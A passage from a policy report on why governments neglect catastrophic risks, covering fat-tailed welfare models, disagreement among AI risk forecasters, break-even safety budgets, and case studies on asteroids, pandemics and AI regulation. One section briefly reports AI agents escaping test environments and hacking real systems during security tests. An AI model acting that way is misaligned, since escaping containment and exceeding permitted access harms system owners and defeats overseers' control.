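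A simple version uses the same kind of welfare function as Jones's model, in which welfare falls in proportion to 1/c as consumption c shrinks. If people lose nine tenths of their consumption, the harm is about 10 units, and if they lose 99% of it, the harm is about 100. Suppose the first outcome has a 1% chance and each further tenfold fall is a tenth as likely. The expected harm is then

1% × 10 + 0.1% × 100 + 0.01% × 1,000 + …

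Every term equals 0.1 and the series never ends, so the total has no limit. A government that took this literally would give up almost all present consumption to make the tail slightly thinner.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under special conditions, where the tail is fat enough and welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition fits badly with how people behave. They accept small risks of death for a somewhat higher wage, which they would not do if death were infinitely bad.

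Nordhaus's objection removes the infinity, but the expected harm then depends on where the harm stops growing. In the example, the expected harm is 0.3 if the harm stops growing once consumption has fallen to a thousandth, and 0.6 if it stops at a millionth. Weitzman accepted that a limit of this kind would make the answer finite, but he pointed out this problem, and nobody has evidence about where the limit lies.

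Calculations based on the value of a statistical life can't produce an infinite answer, because they count each death as about $10 million and only a finite number of people can die. But the $10 million figure comes from people who faced small risks while everyone around them carried on as normal. It may be too low for a death in a catastrophe that also kills the person's family and ends their society.

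### Why large catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

Governments usually judge each project separately and approve those whose benefits exceed their costs. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that this rule can fail when the projects are meant to avert large catastrophes.

Suppose a society faces two equally serious dangers. It would be willing to give up 40% of its consumption forever to remove either one while the other remains, and removing either would cost 30%. Each project passes the cost-benefit test on its own, so under the usual rule the society should do both.

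Under the welfare function from the previous example, Martin and Pindyck's method compares the options by a score:

(1 + sum of benefits) × share of consumption left.

If removing a danger is worth 40% of consumption, the benefit is 1 ÷ 0.6 − 1, or about 0.67. Doing nothing scores 1, removing one danger scores 1.67 × 0.7, or about 1.17, and removing both scores 2.33 × 0.49, or about 1.14. The society should therefore remove only one of the two dangers, since that gives the highest score.

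This happens because the value of removing one danger depends on which others remain. With one danger gone, the future looks better, and people would give up only about 29% of their remaining consumption to remove the second. Removing it still costs 30%, so it is no longer worthwhile, but a ministry that studied either danger alone would not notice this.

Paying for a small project such as Shulman and Thornley's programme, which costs about 0.13% of American GDP a year, would hardly change the value of anything else. At the budgets in Jones's model, the effect would matter a lot. A country that spent 8% of GDP on AI safety would have less money to spend on pandemics and asteroids, and less reason to spend it on them.

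### How far the forecasts disagree

Ord's 10% estimate for AI is the product of a 50% chance that somebody builds human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if they do. Both figures are judgments, and other careful people have arrived at very different numbers.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) spent several months making predictions and trying to persuade one another. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Leaving out the few participants who answered zero, the middle 90% of answers on AI ran from about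 one in a million to 37%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions with what has since happened. On four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%. For instance, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely by then. But forecasters had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture. Across all the questions checked, the two groups were about equally accurate.

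Participants who did well on the tournament's early questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly. Short-term accuracy therefore didn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the following 18 months and found the same order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, specialists underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' risk estimates somewhat, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare. It doesn't prove that the specialists are right, because someone can underestimate how quickly AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

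Newer forecasts suggest that the risk from AI depends on how fast it progresses. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated in mid-2026 the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5% with no assumption about the speed of progress, 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

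AI models now make such forecasts as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median forecast of four leading models in September 2026 was 12.3% by 2100, more than twice the experts' figure. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark that July, but no model or person has a track record of forecasting events nobody has ever seen.

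Some people inside the industry are even more worried. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard way of training AI on human feedback, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Harford is sceptical of such estimates and suggests that people make them up.

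These figures don't all measure the same thing. Ord's covers any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, the panel's covers the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and Hubinger's covers extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that estimates can also differ with assumptions about safeguards or recovery. But different definitions can't explain the range from one in a million to 37%, because those answers were all to the same question.

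### Which budgets survive the disagreement

A break-even calculation avoids having to choose one forecast. It asks how much of the risk a budget would have to remove to pay for itself:

required reduction = cost ÷ (people protected × value of a statistical life).

The table does this for AI, using Shulman and Thornley's unfavourable assumptions of $7 million per life and a ten-year wait discounted at 7%. It counts only American lives. The first budget, $10 billion over ten years, is their allowance for AI safety. The last, $3.1 trillion, is Jones's 1% of GDP for ten years. Where a forecast covers a longer period, the table spreads the risk evenly over that period.

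| Forecast | Chance in ten years | Share of risk that $10 billion must remove | $100 billion | $3.1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Ord | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 25% |
| Tournament specialists | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2% | 68% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 12% | Can't pay |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.05% | 1.7% | 17% | Can't pay |
| Most sceptical 5% | 0.00001% | Can't pay | Can't pay | Can't pay |

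For the expert panel's forecast, the table assumes that exactly 10% of people die, the minimum that would count as a catastrophe. For every other forecast, it assumes that everyone dies, which slightly overstates the deaths implied by Ord's.

A budget of $10 billion passes a cost-benefit test on almost any of these forecasts if it removes about a fiftieth of the risk. Even the median forecast of the superforecasters, who are often quoted as evidence against worrying about AI, justifies far more than $100 million a year if the money does any good. At $100 billion, the project has to be rather effective to pass. At 1% of GDP, even a project that removed the risk completely would fail on the superforecasters' figure.

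The most sceptical participants would reject all three budgets. On their figures, removing the entire risk for ten years would be worth only about $140 million to the United States. They reach this answer by ordinary multiplication, without any rule for ignoring tiny probabilities.

Counting foreign lives equally would make every budget easier to justify. The world has about 24 times as many people as the United States, so each required share would fall by a factor of about 24. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries split the cost of projects too expensive for one of them. For example, a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail their cautious test for the United States alone, but could be worthwhile for a group of countries.

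### Whether the projects would work

Estimates of how much spending would reduce the risk usually have weaker support than estimates of the risk itself, though the risk gets most of the attention. Healy and Malhotra's $15 estimate for ordinary disasters rests on data from thousands of counties that spent different amounts, but Shulman and Thornley have no comparable data. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what people know about ours, and claim that their programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in every thousand. They call this "a low bar" and admit that a full defence would need more space.

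How achievable a cut of 0.1 percentage points looks depends on how high one thinks the risk is. On Ord's figures, it is about 5% of the decade's risk from all three dangers, which sounds achievable. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points is 27% of that risk. That is a lot to expect from a list dominated by pandemic measures, since engineered pandemics make up only about a sixth of the risk. If the true risk is a tenth of what Ord thinks, even 0.1 points would be more than half of it.

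Experts expect modest efforts to reduce the risks from AI but not eliminate them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how severe 24 kinds of AI risk would be by 2030, with and without cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. They expected those efforts to lower the average severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. Even with the efforts, they gave each risk at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome. They probably had much smaller events in mind than the deaths of a tenth of humanity, which the expert panel thought only 0.3% likely by 2030. Half a point on such a scale can't be converted into a percentage of risk removed, so the study suggests that these efforts would help but doesn't show whether they are worth the money.

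How well a project works also depends on what other people do. A wastewater network may detect a new virus weeks early, but that saves lives only if governments act on the warning. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about what most nuclear measures would achieve. For example, taking missiles off high alert could prevent an accidental launch, but some strategists fear it would tempt an enemy to strike first.

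Money may not be the main obstacle to reducing the risk from AI. AI companies have the same problem as countries that wait for others to pay, because a company that slows down alone doesn't stop the race, as Jones notes. More safety research would help only if companies used the results, even when that put them behind their competitors. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for the research, and international controls like those on nuclear weapons.

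Slowing AI progress could be worth more than any research budget. The expert panel's median forecast of the probability of catastrophe was eight percentage points lower with slow progress than with rapid progress. If a policy achieved that reduction, and the catastrophe would kill a tenth of Americans, the policy would save about 2.6 million lives in expectation, worth $26 trillion before discounting. But the panel did not forecast the effect of any policy, and a world where AI progresses slowly without intervention may differ in other ways from one where governments slow it down.

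Slowing AI would cost the government little, but it might cost society a great deal, because faster AI might cure diseases and make people richer. An analysis that counted only government spending would miss most of that cost. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers mortality.

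## What governments did about asteroids, pandemics and advanced AI

Asteroids, pandemics and advanced AI differ in ways that help test the rival explanations for why governments neglect catastrophic risks. An asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation is extremely unlikely, and nobody alive has experienced one. Pandemics recur, and almost everyone remembers Covid-19. AI has not caused a catastrophe, but many specialists think it could within decades. The table shows what we would expect to see under each explanation.

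| Explanation | Asteroids | Pandemics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters reward relief and not prevention | Almost no money | Far more for relief than for prevention | Little action unless voters demand it |
| People discount what they have never experienced | Almost no money | A surge after Covid-19, then a decline | Little action before a serious incident |
| No department is responsible | Money if one agency has the job | Patchy preparation | Delay until some body has the job |
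| Countries or companies wait for others | A rich country pays if it is cheap | Weak treaties | Nobody wants to slow down alone |
| Governments already do enough | Spending close to the value of the harm avoided | The same | The same |

### The search for asteroids

In 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left marks larger than Earth. *Astronomy* (2025), a popular magazine, describes this as a wake-up call for Congress and NASA. In 1998, Congress told NASA to search for asteroids more than a kilometre across, roughly the size at which an impact becomes a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, or some 20% of the total. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) reports 874 found and estimates that about 50 remain, which makes the search about 95% complete.

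In 2005, Congress set NASA the harder goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. An object of that size could devastate a region but would not threaten civilisation. Physics Today's *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids* (2014) reported that NASA had found only 10% of them, although its funding for the search had risen tenfold in five years. NASA missed the deadline, and by April 2025 it had found about 45%, according to an audit by its Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

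NASA's main hope of reaching the goal is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope due to launch by June 2028. It should need 10 to 12 years to finish, which would make NASA about two decades late. A shortage of money delayed the launch from 2026 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

Even so, the telescope has done well in recent budgets. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) proposed cutting planetary science by about a third, from $2.76 billion to $1.89 billion, but raising planetary defence from $297 million to $304 million. Congress then gave the telescope $300 million instead of the $266 million requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. Congress also gave NASA's science programmes nearly twice what the White House had requested, so the telescope's extra money doesn't show special concern about asteroids.

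The White House proposed cuts again the next year. Dreier (2026) calculated in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* that the new proposal would reduce NASA's science funding by 46%. In May, a congressional committee backed another $284 million for the telescope to keep its launch on schedule, according to AGU (2026), an association of earth and space scientists.

Almost all of this money is for one telescope. Under NASA's 2025 plan, planetary defence funding would fall from $346 million in fiscal 2027 to $81 million the year after, once most of the building work was done. Everything else in planetary defence gets only about $40 million a year throughout. The auditors found that one full-time civil servant ran the planetary defence office with help from one contractor. They had made a similar complaint in 2014. The DART mission showed that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's path, but officials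 have warned that nobody has a deflection mission ready to use (The Washington Times, 2026).

### The scare over 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile spotted 2024 YR4, an asteroid with a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Astronomers thought it was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to wreck a city but far too small to cause a global catastrophe. According to The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense*, the estimated chance of impact passed 1% in late January and reached 3.1% by 18 February. Six days later the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004%.

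An estimate that rises and then collapses can look like a mistake, but it is what usually happens when a worrying asteroid is going to miss. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross Earth's orbit somewhere on a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is

12,700 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1.3%.

Better observations then shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance of impact rises to 3.1%. Further observations shorten the line again, and if Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing. Of every 100 scares that reach 3.1%, about 97 should end this way.

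The response followed rules that governments and astronomers had agreed beforehand. When an object's chance of hitting Earth exceeds 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notifies the United Nations and a planning group of 20 space agencies. That group considers how to deflect any object more than 50 metres across that has a more than 1% chance of hitting within 50 years, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth asteroids*. The network's *20th IAWN Mtg Summary* (2025) gives 10% as the point at which countries would start planning on the ground for an impact.

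Nobody had used the formal notification process before. NASA's acting head met officials from other agencies, many of whom were only weeks into their jobs and needed the situation explained. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses*, a member of the network's steering committee said that countries on poor terms had discussed the asteroid together. So the system worked even though many of the politicians and officials knew little about the danger. But the test was easy, because the threat vanished before anyone had to pay for a deflection mission.

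### Why asteroids won steady money

NASA has recently spent about $300 million a year on asteroids, although on a simple reading, both the electoral theory and the idea that people discount unfamiliar dangers predict almost no spending. It has nearly finished the search for asteroids that could cause a global catastrophe.

Part of the reason is that $300 million is only about 90 cents per American, and hardly anyone will vote against a leader over that. A large country can also pay that much without waiting for others.

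Congress also gave the job to one agency and set a target that anyone can check. If NASA has found 45% of the objects and the law requires 90%, a member of Congress can ask why without any scientific training. But the target did not make Congress fund the work promptly. NASA did not confirm the telescope's funding for final design and construction until November 2022, seventeen years after Congress set the goal.

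Asteroid detection also faces no organised opposition. Researchers and companies may fight laboratory safety rules that constrain them, but a telescope restricts nobody and creates work for the contractors who build it. Members of both parties support the programme, and so does the public. In a 2023 Pew poll, 60% of Americans said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 12% for sending people to the Moon. NASA still spends more than twenty times as much on human exploration, so public opinion alone doesn't determine the budget.

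Vivid events may have helped. People could watch the comet hit Jupiter, and in February 2013 an 18-metre object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring more than 1,000 people. But NASA's budget for finding asteroids had already grown from about $4 million in 2009 to about $20 million in 2012, so Chelyabinsk can explain only later increases.

One could argue that governments never neglected asteroids very much. The risk of a planet-wide impact amounts to an expected 800 deaths a year, about 33 of them American. At $10 million a life, removing that risk would be worth about $330 million a year to the United States, close to what NASA now spends on planetary defence. Astronomers have since found about 95% of the large asteroids, none of which is known to be on course to hit Earth in the next century. If only a twentieth of the risk remains, removing it would be worth about $17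 million a year. The case for most of the current budget therefore has to rest on smaller impacts, benefits to other countries, or the value of future generations. This calculation ignores comets, which can arrive with much less warning.

### Warnings and spending before Covid-19

Governments had much better reasons to expect a pandemic than an asteroid impact. In 2005, a dangerous bird flu was spreading in Asia, and President George W. Bush read a history of the 1918 influenza. That November he asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic, and Congress provided most of it within a year. Hardly anyone in Washington remembered 1918, which suggests that a vivid account can substitute for experience, at least for a president.

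The effort didn't last. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, the government handed out about 85 million high-grade masks from the national stockpile and largely failed to replace them. Federal grants that helped states prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019, before adjusting for inflation. In September 2019, three months before Covid-19 appeared, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

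Pandemic preparation also lacked a good measure of success. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the best prepared of 195 countries. The country later recorded more than a million deaths from Covid-19. Astronomers can report how much of an asteroid search is complete, but a health ministry can count laboratories and plans without learning whether they will work together in an emergency.

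After the pandemic began, the United States provided about $4.6 trillion in Covid-19 funding, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Most of it was relief for households, businesses and local governments. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic. That was about 1.4% of the Covid-19 funding, and Congress never funded the plan in full.

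The electoral theory predicts such a gap. Although the gap is much larger than the 16 to 1 ratio of relief to preparedness spending that Healy and Malhotra found for ordinary disasters, the two ratios are not really comparable, because any government, elected or not, would have had to spend heavily once millions of people had lost their jobs. Congress's later decision not to spend another $65 billion on prevention is better evidence for the theory.

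### How the attention faded

Congressional leaders began the retreat in March 2022, while people were still dying of Covid-19, by dropping $15.6 billion of pandemic money from a spending bill. Later that year Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, which should have fixed the problem of risks that belong to no department. But the new administration in 2025 left the office almost without staff. Giving a body legal responsibility for a danger achieves little if the people in charge don't want it to act.

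Other American cuts followed. In August 2025 the health department began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can adapt quickly to a new virus. The administration also dismantled the country's main foreign aid agency, which had paid for disease surveillance abroad. In January 2026 the United States left the WHO.

Forgetting can't fully explain these decisions. Covid-19 left many Americans angry about lockdowns, vaccine mandates and the experts who recommended them, and some of the people who cancelled vaccine projects had opposed such vaccines for years. A vivid disaster can correct neglect only if people remember it and want to prevent another, but some remembered the government's response as the disaster. But surveys that Gilens and colleagues conducted in 2021 and 2023 suggest that ordinary voters had not changed their minds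 much.

Other governments kept negotiating. In May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which commits them to work on prevention and to share vaccines more fairly. They postponed the hardest part, an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous viruses and what they get in return. Poorer countries did not want to hand over samples and then wait longest for the vaccines made from them. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would give the WHO quick access to 20% of their output of pandemic products, at least half of it free. The agreement could not open for signature until member states had adopted the annex, and it needed 60 ratifications to take effect.

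The dispute fits the free-riding explanation fairly well, since each side wants to give up as little as possible. The agreement also leaves governments in control of their own health policy, so the WHO cannot order a lockdown or a vaccine mandate.

For its 2026 Global Risk Report, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries about 28 risks. The perceived importance of biological risks and new pandemics fell more than that of any other risk. Concern about AI and other new technologies rose sharply, and 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war within a year. The first edition, the *UN Global Risk Report*, had listed new pandemics and biological risks among the dangers for which the world was not well enough prepared. The Independent Panel, which had reviewed the handling of Covid-19, agreed with that warning in its response, *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk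 Vulnerabilities*.

The respondents were people the UN regards as stakeholders, not a sample of voters, so their answers suggest that attention also fades among people who follow global risks. They may instead have thought that war had become more urgent, which would be a sensible change of priorities. But nothing since the first report has made pandemics much less likely.

### Government action on AI

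Governments have acted faster on AI than their record on asteroids and pandemics would suggest, though often in ways that are easy to reverse. The European Union agreed on its AI Act in December 2023. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

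In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary arrangement to let the government examine leading AI models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is licensing in practice. The system rests on executive decisions, so a president could drop it as easily as the White House emptied its pandemic office.

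On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman separately suggested that companies agree to limit how far AI exceeds human ability.

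David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out rivals, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Safety advocates, by contrast, thought a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was too weak, because the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Both objections can be partly right, since a company may sincerely fear a danger and still prefer rules that suit it.

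Anthropic's delay in training its next model illustrates the problem of waiting for others. The delay was at least six weeks, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

### What prompted the action on AI

The European law, the American order and the employees' letter all came before 30 July 2026, when Anthropic began to disclose that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. These disclosures therefore didn't cause the earlier steps, although some employees may already have known about the incidents. Expert warnings and the obvious progress of the technology better explain those steps.

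Incidents seem to matter more for enforcement. In December Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission could respond within months because it already had the legal powers. Without them, it would have had to write a law first, as it did in the years before 2023.

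Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation spent heavily on lobbying. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections), opposes separate state rules on AI. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that its backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman, who together gave another $25 million. Greg Brockman is the OpenAI executive who proposed limits on AI in November. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First, which supports binding rules for the leading companies.

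Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's state legislature, ran for Congress. The two networks together spent $21.3 million for or against him, and he lost the primary in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. Other legislators may have concluded that regulating AI is dangerous for their careers, but Bores said the spending had drawn attention to the issue.

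### AI in the November 2026 elections

Many commentators read the midterm elections as a defeat for the AI industry. Voters opposed data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers, in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that groups funded by the cryptocurrency and AI industries backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost had favoured rapid AI development.

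The last figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all House Republicans held that view. If 80% did, for example, one would expect 12 of any 15 losers to hold it too. Republicans lost more than 40 House seats, mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI, so their views on AI may not have hurt them.

Public First provides a slightly better test, because it supported candidates of both parties who were friendly to AI regulation. Gage lists four of its Democrats, who all won, and five of its Republicans, four of whom lost. Some of the seats were safe, and Public First didn't choose candidates at random. Still, party seems to have mattered much more than a candidate's position on AI.

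An exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both findings can be true because a voter can call several issues a major factor, which makes the 56% much weaker evidence that AI drove votes. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that larger shares named corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

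CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their own area, but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Voters did not clearly see Democrats as the party of AI safety either. In September, Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) had reported that voters trusted Republicans slightly more on the issue.

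These findings are mainly about data centres, and opposition to data centres is a poor measure of concern about catastrophe. People told campaigners and researchers that they worried about electricity bills, water, surveillance, jobs and a general loss of control. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported growing concern about AI's effect on the environment. These problems are visible, and many of them affect particular places in the near future. Voters would react to them in much the same way even if AI could not end civilisation.

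Polls about extreme AI find public support for restraint. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. But no November election result shows that this opinion decided a significant number of votes.

Politicians can still respond to opinions that don't decide elections. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached, according to a Democratic adviser quoted by Mills. Leaders might also regulate dangerous AI if they thought voters would blame them for an accident.

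### Whether AI is a low-probability danger

Most experts consider an AI catastrophe much more likely than an asteroid catastrophe, so calling AI a low-probability risk is misleading. The median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, or about 0.07% a year if the risk is constant. That is roughly 7,000 times the yearly chance of a planet-wide asteroid impact.

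A risk of 0.07% a year is still only about 0.3% over a four-year term, which gives a politician about as little electoral reason to act as any other rare catastrophe. A politician who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would see a risk of at least 4% in one term and have a strong personal reason to act. Experts disagree so much that a leader can find a respectable forecast to support either acting or not acting.

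In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, harmful outcomes of AI ranked 30th among risks over the next two years and 5th over the next ten, according to a press release carried by Ritzau, a Danish news agency. A leader who agreed with both rankings would have good reason to leave the problem to a successor. But AI policy may take years to work, so a government that waits until AI ranks high among two-year risks could act too late.

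### The three dangers compared

| | Asteroids | Pandemics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of prevention | About $300 million a year in the US | $6.5–9.3 billion a year in the 2021 White House plan | Little public money, but perhaps large losses from slower progress |
| Visibility | No disaster in living memory, but astronomers can count the objects | Very high during an outbreak, then lower | Frequent small incidents, no catastrophe |
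| Responsible body | NASA | Many health agencies, states and the WHO | The Commission in the EU, unsettled in the US |
| Organised opposition | Almost none | Opponents of vaccine mandates and the WHO | Well-funded companies and investors |
| Result | Nearly all the largest objects found, later goal missed | Huge relief, then cuts | New powers in the EU, reversible measures in the US |

The asteroid programme fits the organisational explanation best. Clear responsibility and a measurable goal led to decades of useful work on a kind of disaster that nobody remembers happening, which counts against the idea that people always ignore unfamiliar dangers. The programme is also consistent with the electoral theory, because it is too cheap to lose politicians many votes. That theory may also explain why Congress was slow to fund the telescope.

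The decline in pandemic funding fits the theory that people discount what they no longer experience, and the preference for relief over prevention fits the electoral theory. Neither theory explains why a government would cancel prevention work it had already begun to fund. Explaining that requires taking into account the backlash against the Covid-19 response, which none of the main theories predicted.

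The case of AI best supports explanations based on competition and organised interests. Many experts don't regard the risk as remote, the public favours restraint, and several company leaders have asked for rules. The main obstacle is that no company or country wants to fall behind, and wealthy opponents can also make regulation politically risky. Voters punished the industry where it caused visible local harm, which is consistent with the electoral theory.

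Government spending on asteroids is close to what a cost-benefit calculation supports, which fits the sceptics' view that governments already do enough. Pandemics are evidence against that view, because the damage from Covid-19 alone would probably justify the cost of preparation.

These three cases cannot settle why governments neglect some risks more than others, especially since most of the evidence comes from one country. Asteroid defence is cheaper than protection against pandemics or advanced AI, faces less opposition and has a more clearly responsible agency, so nobody can tell which of these advantages mattered most. Large volcanic eruptions would be a useful fourth case because monitoring volcanoes is also cheap and has few opponents, but no single agency is responsible for doing it worldwide. If governments neglect volcanoes much more than asteroids, the lack of a responsible agency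 becomes a more likely reason.

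## Whether required risk assessments change what governments do

If governments neglect rare catastrophes partly because no official has to think about them, an obvious remedy is to require someone to assess them regularly and report the results. This is cheap, and hardly anyone opposes it. The United States required such assessments by law in 2022, and Britain has published a national risk register since 2008. The assessments matter only if they lead someone to spend money or decide differently.

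### What the American law requires

Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (S. 4488) in June 2022. Former members of Congress Carson and Rogers urged lawmakers to pass it as an "immediate step" against these risks. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, the original bill would have created an interagency committee to report on whether the government's plans for staying in operation were adequate for each risk.

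The Act that Congress passed has no such committee. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to coordinate an assessment with 16 other offices and departments, including the foreign aid agency that the administration dismantled in 2025.

| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
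| Assess the risks and report to Congress | Secretary, with FEMA | 23 December 2023, then every ten years | RAND study published in 2024 |
| Add an annex on catastrophes to federal operational plans | Secretary, with FEMA | None | No public sign of one |
| Test the annex in a national exercise | FEMA | One year after the annex | No public sign of one |
| Report to Congress on the annex and the exercise | Secretary, with FEMA | One year after the exercise | No public sign of one |

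The exercise is due a set time after the annex is written, and the final report is due a set time after the exercise, so a department that never writes the annex never misses either deadline.

The annex has to explain how the government would meet civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. Its planners must assume that power, transport and water systems may have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces can offer little help. The annex deals with surviving a catastrophe, however, and no part of the Act requires anyone to make one less likely.

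The duty to write the annex was still in force in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2026). The department may have drafted one without publishing it. But FEMA, which must run the exercise, has also had to worry about its own future. President Trump called for dissolving the agency in its current form on the fourth day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026).

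The Act also does little to help an official who wants to go further. It provides no money for reducing the risks, and the U.S. Code states that the Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

### What the RAND study found

The department gave the assessment to a research centre that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, runs for it. Willis and colleagues reviewed what is known about six hazards. For each hazard, they described its likelihood and consequences where they could, what drives the risk, whether the risk is likely to change within ten years, and what might reduce it.

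| Hazard | Expected trend over ten years | Quality of the evidence | Ways to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Apparently rising, but very uncertain | Little data or rigorous modelling | Safer systems, human oversight, a pause in development |
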